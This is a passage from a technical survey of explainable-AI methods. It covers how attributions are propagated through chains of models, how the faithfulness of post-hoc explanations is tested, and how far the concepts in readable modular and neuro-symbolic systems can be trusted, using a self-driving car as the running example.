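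An engineer could fix this example by using the weights of the linear components directly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the more general limitation that two systems can compute the same function but receive different attributions. If a single component computed $y=2a$, the rule would give 2 and 0 in every such case. The explanation therefore depends partly on where the designers drew the boundaries between components, even if moving them would not change the car's behaviour.

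### How the baseline changes the answer

An attribution explains why the output differs from the output on the baseline, so changing the baseline changes what is being explained. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network that predicts from health-survey data whether a person will die within 15 years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age and gender were prominent in the attributions. When they compared him with other older men, the effect of gender disappeared, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. The network and the man's data were the same in both comparisons, and neither set of attributions is wrong.

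A poorly chosen baseline can also hide an input's contribution. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel in the actual image matches it and so receives no credit, even when the pixel belongs to a black horse that the network recognises. When Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier using 1,000 random training images as baselines instead, dark pixels received much more credit.

They recommend calculating attributions against each baseline separately and then averaging them. For nonlinear models, this can give a different result from averaging the baselines first. Suppose two baseline scenes give the planner above scores of 0 and 10, which produce braking of 0 and 7. The scene being explained has a score of 5, which produces braking of 2. That is 2 more than in the first baseline scene and 5 less than in the second, so the average attribution is −1.5. Averaging the baseline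 scores first gives 5, the same score as in the scene being explained, so the attribution would be zero.

For the car that did not brake, a more useful baseline is a similar scene in which it would have braked. With the same object ahead and no car behind, the score is 5 and the braking is 2. Braking in the actual scene is 2 lower, and the rescale rule correctly assigns the whole difference to the car behind. Regulators who receive an attribution should therefore also ask for its baseline, since a manufacturer could make the car behind look irrelevant by using an empty road instead.

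### Tests on mixed and separately owned models

Chen and colleagues tested their method, G-DeepSHAP, on chains that combine different types of model. In one, an image network converted pictures of handwritten digits into features, and a set of decision trees used the features to recognise zeros with 99.8 per cent accuracy. They compared G-DeepSHAP with three methods that run the whole chain many times on altered inputs. KernelSHAP and IME estimate Shapley values by sampling, and LIME fits a simple model around the input. The comparison used an ablation test, which measured how much the output changed when average values replaced the 10 per cent of pixels with the largest positive or negative attributions.

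G-DeepSHAP identified influential pixels better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME, and it was roughly ten times faster than the fastest alternative. The comparison used five images at a time and was repeated 20 times. The speed advantage depends partly on how many samples the other methods take, which was 100,000 each in the preprint.

The second test concerned a chain whose components might belong to different companies. Chen and colleagues divided data on applicants for home-equity loans into three parts. They trained a fraud model on one part and a credit model on another. A bank model then used the scores from both, along with the remaining data, to predict repayment. Its area under the curve was 0.681, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An explanation of the bank model alone showed that the two scores were very important, which would tell an applicant little. After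 propagation, the important inputs included the months since the applicant's oldest account opened and the months since the latest missed payment.

In this arrangement, the bank explains its own model and sends each scoring company the credit that its score received. The companies pass the credit back through their models and return the results, so nobody has to share a model. Chen and colleagues tested the method by removing the five inputs with the largest positive or negative attributions. It performed about as well as the best alternatives and was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME. But they simulated the companies and trained both scoring models to predict loan risk. The procedure also requires every company to cooperate and use the same baselines. If one refuses, the bank can't trace the credit past that company's score. The bank can check that the returned credit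 adds up, but a company could move credit from an embarrassing input to a harmless one without changing the total.

An engineer can also treat a model's error as the last step in the chain and ask which inputs made the prediction worse. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on survey data from 1999 to 2008, then converted body weight from kilograms to pounds in two later survey rounds. Attributions of the error identified weight as a source among people who had died, but not clearly among survivors. The model treated higher weight as protective, so the larger values made it more confident in its correct predictions for survivors. The method can help find a fault in one component's data, though it may miss the fault in some groups.

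Ablation shows whether a method finds influential inputs, but it doesn't measure how close the individual shares are to the exact ones. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, made a more direct comparison. They attributed a trading model's portfolio weights to its inputs, then passed the attributions through the formulas for turnover, returns and the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. They used local slopes instead of the rescale rule, so their results describe small changes to the existing inputs. For the Sharpe ratio, the correlation between their attributions and estimated Shapley values was about 0.76 for a tree model and 0.90 for a neural network. About 10 per cent of the attributions were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with the 5 per cent expected by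 chance. Only the first step in this chain is a learned model, so a chain of several learned components could give worse results.

Liang and colleagues also used the attributions to adjust how strongly each input affected later trades. For 2006–2024, this adjustment, with attributions smoothed over time, raised the neural network's Sharpe ratio after trading costs from 0.575 to 0.825. This suggests that the attributions contained useful information about the whole chain, although much of the gain came from halving turnover, which reduced costs.

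Attributions are less useful when the last component is not part of the system that produced the behaviour. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) converted internal values of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into 32,768 features and trained separate classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from them. They used SHAP to attribute one classifier's output to 116 features, then altered each feature and measured whether the language model became more likely to continue with "wonderful" than with "awful". The sizes of the attributions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the sizes of the measured effects, and their signs did not reliably predict the direction. Part of the mismatch may arise because the classifier plays no role in choosing the language model's next word.

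Chen and colleagues recommend their method mainly for debugging and for finding patterns that deserve closer study. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer exact methods or interpretable models where these are feasible. They still propose the method for credit scoring because different companies own the models, which usually rules out the alternatives.

### Loops, memory and text

In the composition $h_k\circ\cdots\circ h_1$, each component runs once and passes its output forward. A car repeats the whole process many times a second, and its tracker stores objects from earlier images. An engineer can treat each run of a component as a new component, but three components that run ten times a second for eight seconds make a chain of 240. The baseline must then specify what the tracker had stored at the start. If the car had braked earlier, its cameras would also have recorded different images,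 so the chain needs a model of the road to connect each action to the next image.

Branches are easier to handle than loops. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide credit among the arrows in a graph that shows which inputs influence one another. In a car, this could separate the direct effect of speed on the planner from its effect through the predictor. However, they designed the method for inputs to a single model, and it needs a known graph without loops.

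Another problem is that a slope is undefined when an intermediate output is a category, such as "person", rather than a number, because a category cannot change by a small amount. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), which traces a medical model's internal values back to patient data, therefore uses attention weights for categories, although these can be noisy for individual patients. The rescale rule can still work if the detector outputs a number for each category, because the rule compares two values and does not need a slope.

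When language-model agents pass free text to each other, there is no obvious numerical difference to divide among the inputs. *TracLLM* (2025) provides one by measuring how likely the model is to produce the same output when it receives only some of the texts in its context. If the model's owner doesn't reveal these probabilities, the method measures how much the wording of the new output overlaps with the original. This measure is weaker because two answers can share most of their words and have opposite meanings.

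*Tokengeist* (2026) extends attribution to conversations by finding the earlier messages that a statement depends on, then doing the same for each of those messages until it reaches the original sources. In one example, an agent promises a full refund from travel insurance in message 28. The promise depends on an eligibility decision in message 24, which combines the customer's health reason in message 23 with an insurance record that a tool returned in message 9. The search for that record started from a customer number in message 3. This procedure follows information through memory, which the rescale rule alone does not do, but it does not guarantee that the sources' shares add up.

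A single agent action can also contain several decisions with different sources. An agent that issues a refund may take its authority from a company policy and the amount from an invoice, so a single ranking of earlier messages would mix up the sources of the two decisions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) therefore has the auditor state in words which aspect of the action to trace. It also notes that many deployed agents rely on models that outsiders can use only through a paid or public interface. Auditors of such agents commonly have to rerun the model on altered inputs or ask another language model to analyse the whole trace, and both take a lot of computation when runs are long.

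## Controlled tests of post-hoc explanations

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input, the model or the task in a known way and checking whether the explanation fits what happens. Each test detects some unfaithful explanations and misses others.

### Deleting and inserting inputs

The most common tests start from a heat map that ranks an image's pixels by importance. In the deletion test, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes, a researcher replaces the top-ranked pixels with a neutral value, records the model's output, and repeats this down the ranking until every pixel is replaced. The score is the area under the curve of outputs. A low area is good, because removing the important pixels should make the output drop sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a neutral image and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so a high area is good.

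Suppose the car's detector gives a clearly visible pedestrian a "person" score of 0.9, and the image has three regions: the legs, the packages and the road. One map ranks the regions in that order. Covering the legs lowers the score to 0.3, covering the packages as well lowers it to 0.2, and covering all three lowers it to 0, for an average of about 0.17. A map with the reverse ranking might give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0, for an average of about 0.57. The first map does better because its top-ranked region has more control over the output, at least under this kind of deletion.

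*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the value used to replace deleted features strongly affects which explanation method comes out best. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may also fall simply because the model never saw images with deleted regions in training. For example, a detector trained on photographs might miss a pedestrian because a black rectangle is unfamiliar, whatever the rectangle covers.

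An explanation can also pass by exploiting the model, which a score based on outputs alone can't detect. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built a method that searches for the pixel ranking with the highest insertion score. They then identified the internal channels behind each original prediction by switching off channels one by one, starting with the one that lowered the predicted class's probability most, until the probability had halved. When they repeated the insertion test with those channels off, the optimised rankings for convolutional networks kept about 79 to 82 per cent of their score. The chosen pixels were producing the right answer largely through parts of the network that had not been essential on the full image. The search could also produce the target prediction from an all-black input.

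*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that a deliberately incorrect heat map called Fake-CAM outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. Researchers also score attributions for completeness, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to be complete pass this test trivially.

### What deletion does to the next component

In a pipeline, altering the image can also give later components unfamiliar inputs. If an engineer covers the pedestrian with a grey patch, the detector might list a large flat object, a box with odd proportions, or nothing. The planner may then receive a list unlike any it met in training. A change in braking could come from the information the patch removed, the detector's reaction to the patch, or the planner's reaction to the strange list. The test therefore measures the car outside the normal operation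 that the heat map was supposed to explain.

A deletion can also have too little effect. Suppose the detector passes on only its most likely label, and covering the legs lowers its confidence in "person" from 0.9 to 0.6. The label stays the same, so the planner still brakes and the legs appear irrelevant. Covering a little more of the image changes the label, and the test attributes the whole effect to the last region covered. Researchers have run these tests mostly on single models, so the size of such errors in working pipelines is largely unknown.

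Madsen and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to train the model on partly masked inputs so that inputs with deletions resemble its training data. Researchers have done this with general-purpose language models. In a car, the engineer would also have to train the planner on the lists that the detector produces from masked images. It is simpler to edit the object list directly, for example by changing "unknown" to "person". This keeps the planner's input realistic but does not test the detector.

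### Retraining after removal

An earlier way to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs was to retrain it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The researcher removes the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest from the dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. The training is repeated five times for each explanation method and each level of removal. If accuracy falls, the removed inputs carried information that the rest did not. On artificial data where the informative inputs were known, a ranking that put the useless inputs first did not lower accuracy until 75 per cent of the inputs had been removed, when removal reached the informative ones.

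If accuracy does not fall, the ranking may still be right. When two inputs carry the same information, such as a camera and a radar that both register an obstacle, accuracy might not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that the test has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. The 2021 paper on predictive information had already found that smoothing one method's maps raised its result to the level of the best.

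The larger problem is that retraining produces a different model. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that ROAR mainly indicates whether a method identifies the key features of the dataset. If the car's detector recognises people only by their faces, a map that highlights legs is unfaithful, but it could still pass ROAR because legs are useful to a newly trained detector. In a jointly trained system, retraining would also let every component adapt to the missing inputs, so the new car's components might divide the work differently from those in the car that crashed.

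### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed changing the model instead of the input. For the linear function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so an explanation based on the gradient must change when the weights do. In a deep network, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or one layer at a time, and compares the heat maps before and after. In a second version, the researcher trains the model on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both versions to detectors like the car's first component.

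Passing a weight-randomization test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. If a faithful ranking passes, its reverse also passes, because the two always change together. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that random weights make the model's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a saliency map could change for reasons largely unrelated to what the model had learned.

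Failing a sanity check isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed several objects in each image and trained one model to classify a shape and another to classify a digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered to each model and passed the modified check. Its failure on the original check may therefore have depended partly on the task.

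The randomisation test is easy to extend to several components. If a heat map meant to explain the car's braking stays the same when the planner's weights are randomised, it cannot explain how the planner used the detector's output.

### Planting a known cause

The shape-and-digit task works as a test because the researchers know which object determines the label. They can also plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a mark on every image of one class, and check whether explanations of the trained model reveal it. Madsen and colleagues report that faithfulness test results vary with the task and the model, so a method that finds a shortcut in one model may miss it in another. A method that highlights anything bright would also highlight a bright mark whether or not the model used it.

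Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, planted the feature after training instead. They trained one network to distinguish circles from squares, then added a bright pixel to the corner of every test image that showed a square. The network had learned to classify without this pixel, so they expected a faithful explanation to ignore it. They use the term "explanatory inversion" for an explanation that works backwards from the output, in this case by highlighting the pixel because it coincides with the answer.

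They measure inversion with the score

$$IS=\sqrt{\frac{R^2+(1-F)^2}{2}},$$

where lower is better. $F$ measures whether inputs with large attributions have large effects on the output, and $R$ measures how closely an input's attribution follows the output when that input changes. The score increased in all 15 combinations of model and explanation method after they planted the feature. For SHAP on the image network, it rose from 46 to 63 per cent.

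However, the score has a serious flaw. In a linear model, changing one input changes its exact attribution and the output by the same amount. The two are perfectly correlated, so $R=1$ and the score is at least 0.71 even if $F$ is perfect, which would mark a correct explanation as badly inverted. Tan and colleagues confirmed the models' accuracy on the original test images, but a network that has never seen a bright corner pixel may still respond to one, and highlighting that pixel would then be accurate. Their remedy reduces attributions that fluctuate under small changes to the input. On average it made the increase in the score 1.8 percentage points smaller, but the increase became larger in four of the 15 combinations.

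### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two quantities that researchers can estimate from ordinary inputs, without deleting anything. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output, $e(x)$ its explanation, and $x'$ another input drawn at random from those the system meets in use. Then

$$\text{consistency}(x)=\Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,e(x')=e(x)\bigr],$$

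$$\text{sufficiency}(x)=\Pr\bigl[f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,e(x)\text{ is true of }x'\bigr].$$

Consistency is high if inputs that receive the same explanation also receive the same output. Sufficiency is stricter in one respect, because it also counts inputs for which that explanation would be true but the system gave a different explanation.

Suppose the car meets ten scenes with an object ahead, and its planner brakes if the object is labelled a person or no car is close behind.

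| Number of scenes | Labelled a person? | Car close behind? | Decision | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | yes | drive on | "A car is close behind" |
| 2 | yes | yes | brake | "The object is a person" |
| 4 | no | no | brake | "No car is close behind" |

Each explanation always accompanies the same decision, so all three have a consistency of 1. But a car is close behind in six scenes, and the planner drives on in only four of them, so the sufficiency of "a car is close behind" is 4/6, or about 0.67. The other two explanations have a sufficiency of 1, and the average over the ten scenes is about 0.87. "A car is close behind" scores lower because it omits the label, as did the first answer that Winikoff's investigator received, which blamed the car behind.

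The result depends on where the car drives. If the second row contained four scenes instead of two, the first explanation would be true of eight scenes and its sufficiency would fall to 0.5, with no change to the planner. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that engineers may have to reassess faithfulness for each new setting.

Consistency is how accurately someone could guess the output from the explanation alone, if they guessed each output as often as it occurs with that explanation. An explanation that contains the output therefore passes. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its attributions add up to the output minus a constant, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they may still reveal nothing about how the output would respond to a change in the input. Giving every input a unique explanation also passes, because no two inputs share an explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues show that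 faithfulness cannot be verified from data unless explanations recur.

High sufficiency does not establish a cause either. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a landscape as savannah and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". If the classifier responds to dry grass, and every zebra in the test images stands on dry grass, the explanation is perfectly consistent and sufficient but wrong about how the classifier works. Only an image of a zebra away from dry grass would reveal the error.

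### Training explainers to pass the tests

If these tests measured faithfulness well, researchers could train a network to produce explanations that pass them. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten metrics. Four compare the total attribution of a set of inputs with the effect of removing it, and six check how explanations rank inputs by importance, as deletion and insertion do. *DeepFaith* generates explanations with existing techniques, discards those that score poorly on any of the ten metrics, and trains a new network to imitate the rest. The training gradually shifts from imitation towards directly optimising the correlation between attributions and the effects of removal.

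Guo and colleagues prove that one set of attributions can be optimal on all ten metrics, but the proof assumes that some scores rank every set of inputs by the effect of removing it, and such scores may not exist. In the collision, removing the car behind would have caused braking, but removing both it and the object ahead would not. DeepFaith's scores cannot be negative, so the combined score of the two must be at least as high as that of the car behind alone, although removing both has no effect.

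DeepFaith had or tied for the best average rank across the metrics in tests on 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same metrics were used to select its training examples and to evaluate it. A method can also rank well with poor absolute scores. For one image model, two of DeepFaith's correlations with the effects of removal were only 0.026 and 0.014, where 1 would be perfect. The trained explainer runs without access to the model it explains, so if an engineer updated that model or randomised its weights, DeepFaith would produce the same heat maps until someone retrained it.

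Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, defend direct optimisation. They train an explainer to maximise the area under the insertion curve and report that it also passes the weight-randomisation test and does well on other metrics, including robustness. This is better evidence, because the explainer was not trained on those other tests. But they assume that faithfulness in this sense is desirable, and none of their tests checks whether the selected pixels work through the same internal channels as the full image. Zhang and McMillan's optimised maps had the highest insertion scores but failed that check.

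Optimising an explainer for a metric therefore makes it faithful only to the extent that the metric measures faithfulness, and it rewards explanations that exploit the metric's gaps. Madsen and colleagues describe another gap, in which an explainer trained jointly with the model learns to encode the prediction in its explanation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that a language model explaining itself can pass one test by repeating the whole input. Zhang and McMillan reduced the problem in their method by blocking optimisation steps that would push the network's internal values away from those it produces for the original image. An engineer who optimises for one test should at least reserve a different kind of test for the final evaluation.

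### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the system will do in other situations, a property called simulatability. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses simulatability to evaluate language models that explain another model. These language models select explanation tools, read the results and write an answer in plain language. That answer can make an unreliable heat map or attribution sound authoritative. The paper's system, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), checks the answer before the user sees it.

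FAX writes a draft and splits it into separate claims. The draft might claim, for example, that a game-playing model made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX notes whether each claim rests on a direct test, a less reliable tool such as SHAP, or the language model's own assumptions. It then tests the doubtful claims by editing the situation and running the target model again, with up to three tests per claim. If the model still makes the pickaxe after FAX removes the iron, this refutes the claim, and FAX removes or rewrites it. FAX keeps claims that pass and either omits inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain.

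Kim and colleagues evaluated FAX on Crafter, an open-world survival game, using three models they had trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a model, a situation and a question. After reading an explanation, an evaluator language model makes five predictions about what the scenario's model would do in edited situations. The researchers then run the model in those situations, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

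FAX scored 0.46. The best alternative, a dashboard that shows the output of several explanation tools directly, scored 0.20. FAX without the verification step scored 0.17, even though other language-model ratings placed its answers at least as high as FAX's for fluency, relevance and informativeness. A version that rewrote its draft after general reflection, without testing any claims, scored 0.18. When Kim and colleagues rescored identical drafts in a separate run, FAX beat this version by 0.22 on average and in 34 of the 41 scenarios. The gain therefore came from the verification step rather than rewriting, although no comparison system received the same number of extra model runs without targeted claims.

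Even so, more than half of the predictions based on FAX's explanations were wrong. The predictions also differ between explanations, so the tests may be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims. FAX and the benchmark both check claims by editing situations, so part of the gain may reflect preparation for this type of test. The same language model wrote and evaluated the explanations, and no people took part. Verification also increased usage from 15,000 tokens (units of text) per question to about 39,000.

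An unfaithful explanation can also pass a test because the predictor already knows about the task. Kim and colleagues ran a second evaluation on three well-known tabular datasets, in which classifiers predict diabetes, criminal reoffending and credit risk. The predictor had to say whether an edit would raise or lower the classifier's estimate, so guessing would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to the classifiers or any explanation tool scored 0.74, higher than FAX at 0.70. The language model and an accurate classifier had both learned that high glucose suggests diabetes, so the test rewarded knowledge of the task rather than knowledge of the classifier.

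To separate the two, Kim and colleagues removed the most important input from each dataset (glucose, the number of prior crimes or the loan amount) and retrained the classifiers. The language model without tools still treated these inputs as important. Its average score fell to 0.60 in the results table, or 0.68 in the text, while FAX scored 0.71. The effect varied between datasets, and the language model without tools improved on diabetes.

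The same confusion could arise with a driving system. People can predict without an explanation that a car will brake for a pedestrian in plain view. A better test would use scenes in which the car does something a sensible driver would not, such as failing to brake when packages hide a pedestrian's outline, and check whether the explanation lets people predict it.

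## Checking the intermediate outputs of systems built to be readable

Post-hoc explanations need all this testing because they are separate from the computation they describe and may not match it. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that a post-hoc explanation can't match a model everywhere, since it would then be the model. She concluded that people should use models they can read directly for high-stakes decisions. If a car's planner really works by the rule "brake if the list contains a person ahead", then the rule and the list are the explanation, and there is no separate account that could differ from them.

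The argument holds for a model whose every step is readable, such as a short set of rules applied to well-defined inputs. Systems of several learned components are usually less readable, because a component may not do what its name implies. Engineers can check for this by comparing each intermediate output with what a person would expect.

### Checking modules one by one

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, made this comparison for neural module networks, which turn a sentence into a program and run it with small learned networks called modules. To decide whether "all the dogs are black" is true of a pair of photographs, one module finds the dogs, another keeps the black ones, a third counts each group, and a last step compares the counts. The finding and filtering modules give a probability to every box that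 an object detector has drawn, so anyone can see which boxes they selected.

Engineers typically train such networks only on final answers, and earlier researchers had mostly judged the modules by looking at a few examples. Subramanian and colleagues instead collected the correct output of every module for 536 examples with photographs and 215 questions about written passages. They also supplied the correct program for each example, so a wrong program could not cause a wrong output.

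For photographs, precision is the share of the boxes a module chooses that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct boxes that it chooses. If a photograph shows four dogs and a module meant to find them chooses two of the dogs and a cat, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1/2. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. In this example it is about 0.57.

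| Version of the network | Correct answers (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7 | | | |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Counting by simple addition | 68.4 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Small counting module | 69.6 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Small counting module, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Small counting module, extra supervision | 69.6 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
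| Small counting module, both changes | 68.7 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Each score is an average over examples, so the F1 in a row cannot be calculated from the precision and recall beside it. The highest possible F1 is 0.89, because the modules can only select from the detector's boxes, and some objects have no box that fits.

The version with the flexible counting module answered almost as well as a network without modules, but its F1 was only 0.11. The counting module received the boxes' visual content as well as the earlier modules' probabilities, so it could find and filter the objects itself. Training on final answers therefore did little to make the earlier modules mark the right boxes. In one example, the count was correct even though the finding module's probabilities were meaningless for most boxes.

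Simple addition prevents this. If the count is just the sum of the probabilities, it can only reach three when the earlier modules give high probabilities to about three boxes, so errors in the count correct those modules during training. But addition can also miscount, because twenty boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each add up to one object that isn't there, and two overlapping boxes count the same dog twice. The small counting module, which has fewer than 300 parameters, learns to ignore overlaps and improbable boxes, and still has no access to the visual content.

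The modules also received too much information from the sentence. Modern language networks represent each word differently depending on the words around it. A module meant to find llamas selected none, presumably because the word "eating" had influenced its input and no llama in the picture was eating. When Subramanian and colleagues hid the other words, the module found the llamas.

Extra supervision meant first training the finding and filtering modules on a different dataset with labelled boxes. This raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy, and it raised accuracy by 1.4 points in the version with isolated words. The most faithful version is 2.5 points less accurate than the one with the flexible counter, but the restricted counter and the isolated words caused this loss.

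Results on written passages were similar. The measure there is a penalty that grows as a module gives less probability to the correct words. Extra supervision reduced the penalty from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Another version included a module that could read the answer straight from the passage and skip every other step. Removing that module made the system more readable, cutting the penalty from 9.5 to 6.9, but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

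Subramanian and colleagues call their measure module-wise faithfulness, but it measures whether outputs are correct by human standards. In the running example, the detector listed a pedestrian as an unknown object. The entry was wrong, but it belongs in a faithful explanation of the crash because the planner acted on it. A low F1 can therefore mean that a module makes mistakes or that later modules work around it, and the second is more likely when final answers remain accurate. A high F1 doesn't prove that later modules use the output. Experiments that change the object list can test whether a driving planner uses it.

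Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. In the most faithful version, the finding module scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the dataset, but 0.05 on safety pins. Similarly, an engineer who checked a car's object list mainly on ordinary traffic might conclude that the list was reliable but learn little about its accuracy for pedestrians carrying packages.

More faithful modules did not always generalise better. On photographs, the least faithful version tended to do best on new kinds of program. On text, supervising the modules raised the answer score on unfamiliar types of question from 32.3 to 78.3.

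### Correct decisions from wrong concepts

If flexible later components are the problem, engineers could replace them with a fixed rule. In many neuro-symbolic systems, a network detects a few concepts in an image, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a logical rule written by people turns them into a decision. The rule has no access to the image, so it can't identify the concepts itself. However, engineers usually train the network with only the correct decisions as labels, because labelling concepts is expensive.

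*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews reasoning shortcuts, which are failures where a system makes correct decisions from concepts that do not match their names. Its main example is the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The table shows three ways the network could label the same scenes.

| Actual scene | Intended report | Swapped report | Merged report | Decision |
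|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither | go |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | both | both | red light | stop |

All three produce the correct decision in every scene, so training on decisions can't distinguish them. To count all such mappings, group the scenes by decision. Only one type of scene leads to "go", so the network must report it correctly. Three types lead to "stop", and the network can report each of them as any of the three without changing the decision. The number of mappings that preserve every decision is therefore

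$$1^1\times 3^3=27.$$

One deterministic mapping is intended and 26 are reasoning shortcuts. A mapping is deterministic if the network always gives the same report for the same type of scene. A network can also mix several mappings, for example by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability.

More driving data would not help, because all 27 mappings give the same driving decision for every possible image. Connecting the network to the rule differently would not help either, because Marconato and colleagues show that all the neuro-symbolic designs they consider have the same deterministic shortcuts. The number of mappings also grows very fast with the number of concepts. If the car also needs a green light to drive on, seven of the eight combinations of three concepts lead to "stop", which gives $7^7=823{,}543$ mappings.

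The swapped mapping makes no difference to a passenger who only cares whether the car stops, as Marconato and colleagues point out. But the car's explanations are wrong, because it stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light. Reusing the concepts is also dangerous. Suppose an engineer installs the same network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is in the road. With the swapped mapping, the ambulance would classify a pedestrian as a red light and drive on. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians could similarly mislead a regulator if the "pedestrian" in the proof is an output that responds to red lights.

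### Measured concept quality and the cost of improving it

The count shows what training permits. Measurements suggest that, in practice, networks often don't learn the intended concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested standard neuro-symbolic methods on tasks from rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts. In one task, the system sees two handwritten digits and learns from their sum. Three widely used methods had F1 scores of only 0.04 to 0.05 for recognising the digits. In another task, with coloured geometric shapes, the scores for colour and shape were 0.20 to 0.25.

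The most realistic task is BDD-OIA, which contains dashcam images, the actions open to the driver, and 21 concepts that serve as reasons for those actions. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested one method on it, which had a concept F1 of 0.08 and a concept collapse of 0.82. The collapse score means, roughly, that the method never used 82 per cent of the concept combinations it could have reported.

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. In the example with 27 mappings, suppose the engineer labels images that show only a red light and the network learns to report them correctly. It can still misreport two types of scene, which leaves $3^2=9$ mappings. Also labelling images that show only a pedestrian leaves 3, and adding labels for images that show both leaves only the intended mapping. In the worst case, the engineer has to label every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations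 doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. Labelling a few concepts thoroughly may achieve little. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and every 9 in the digit task, concept F1 remained between 0.01 and 0.22.

A second task can provide some of the missing information without any concept labels. If the engineer also trains the network on the ambulance's decisions, it has to distinguish scenes with a pedestrian from scenes with only a red light. By the same method of counting, 4 mappings remain instead of 27, assuming that the system is given information about the emergency and that the network reads the image the same way in both tasks. Three of the 4 are shortcuts, and their only errors are about whether a red light is also present when there is a pedestrian. This approach requires a second set of correct decisions, and Marconato and colleagues note that it may be hard to find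 a natural task that removes every shortcut.

A cheaper form of labelling uses prototypes. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. The prototype of a concept is the average position of a few labelled examples, and a new image probably shows the concept if it lies close to that prototype. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method, the probability of concept $c$ for an image at position $z$ is

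$$p(c)=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-\lVert z-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the prototype and the sum covers all the mutually exclusive alternatives. An image at a squared distance of 1 from "pedestrian" and 2 from "no pedestrian" has a 73 per cent probability of showing a pedestrian.

With one labelled image per concept, prototypes raised concept F1 to 0.95–0.98 on the digits and 0.90–0.94 on the shapes. But every concept needs a labelled image. For the method that scored 0.94 on shapes, F1 fell to 0.65 when one concept had no label and to 0.42 when two had none.

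On BDD-OIA, prototypes from 126 labelled images reduced collapse from 0.82 to 0.35 but raised concept F1 only from 0.08 to 0.16. The variation reported for the two F1 scores (0.13 and 0.15) is larger than the difference between them. A driver could not rely on an explanation made from such concepts, though Andolfi and Giunchiglia present the result as a clear improvement. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that images of the same concept lie close together, which is probably less true of busy street scenes than of single digits. They also found that a standard method given the same labelled images got worse at recognising concepts as they added images labelled only with decisions, so collecting more data can make a system's explanations less reliable.

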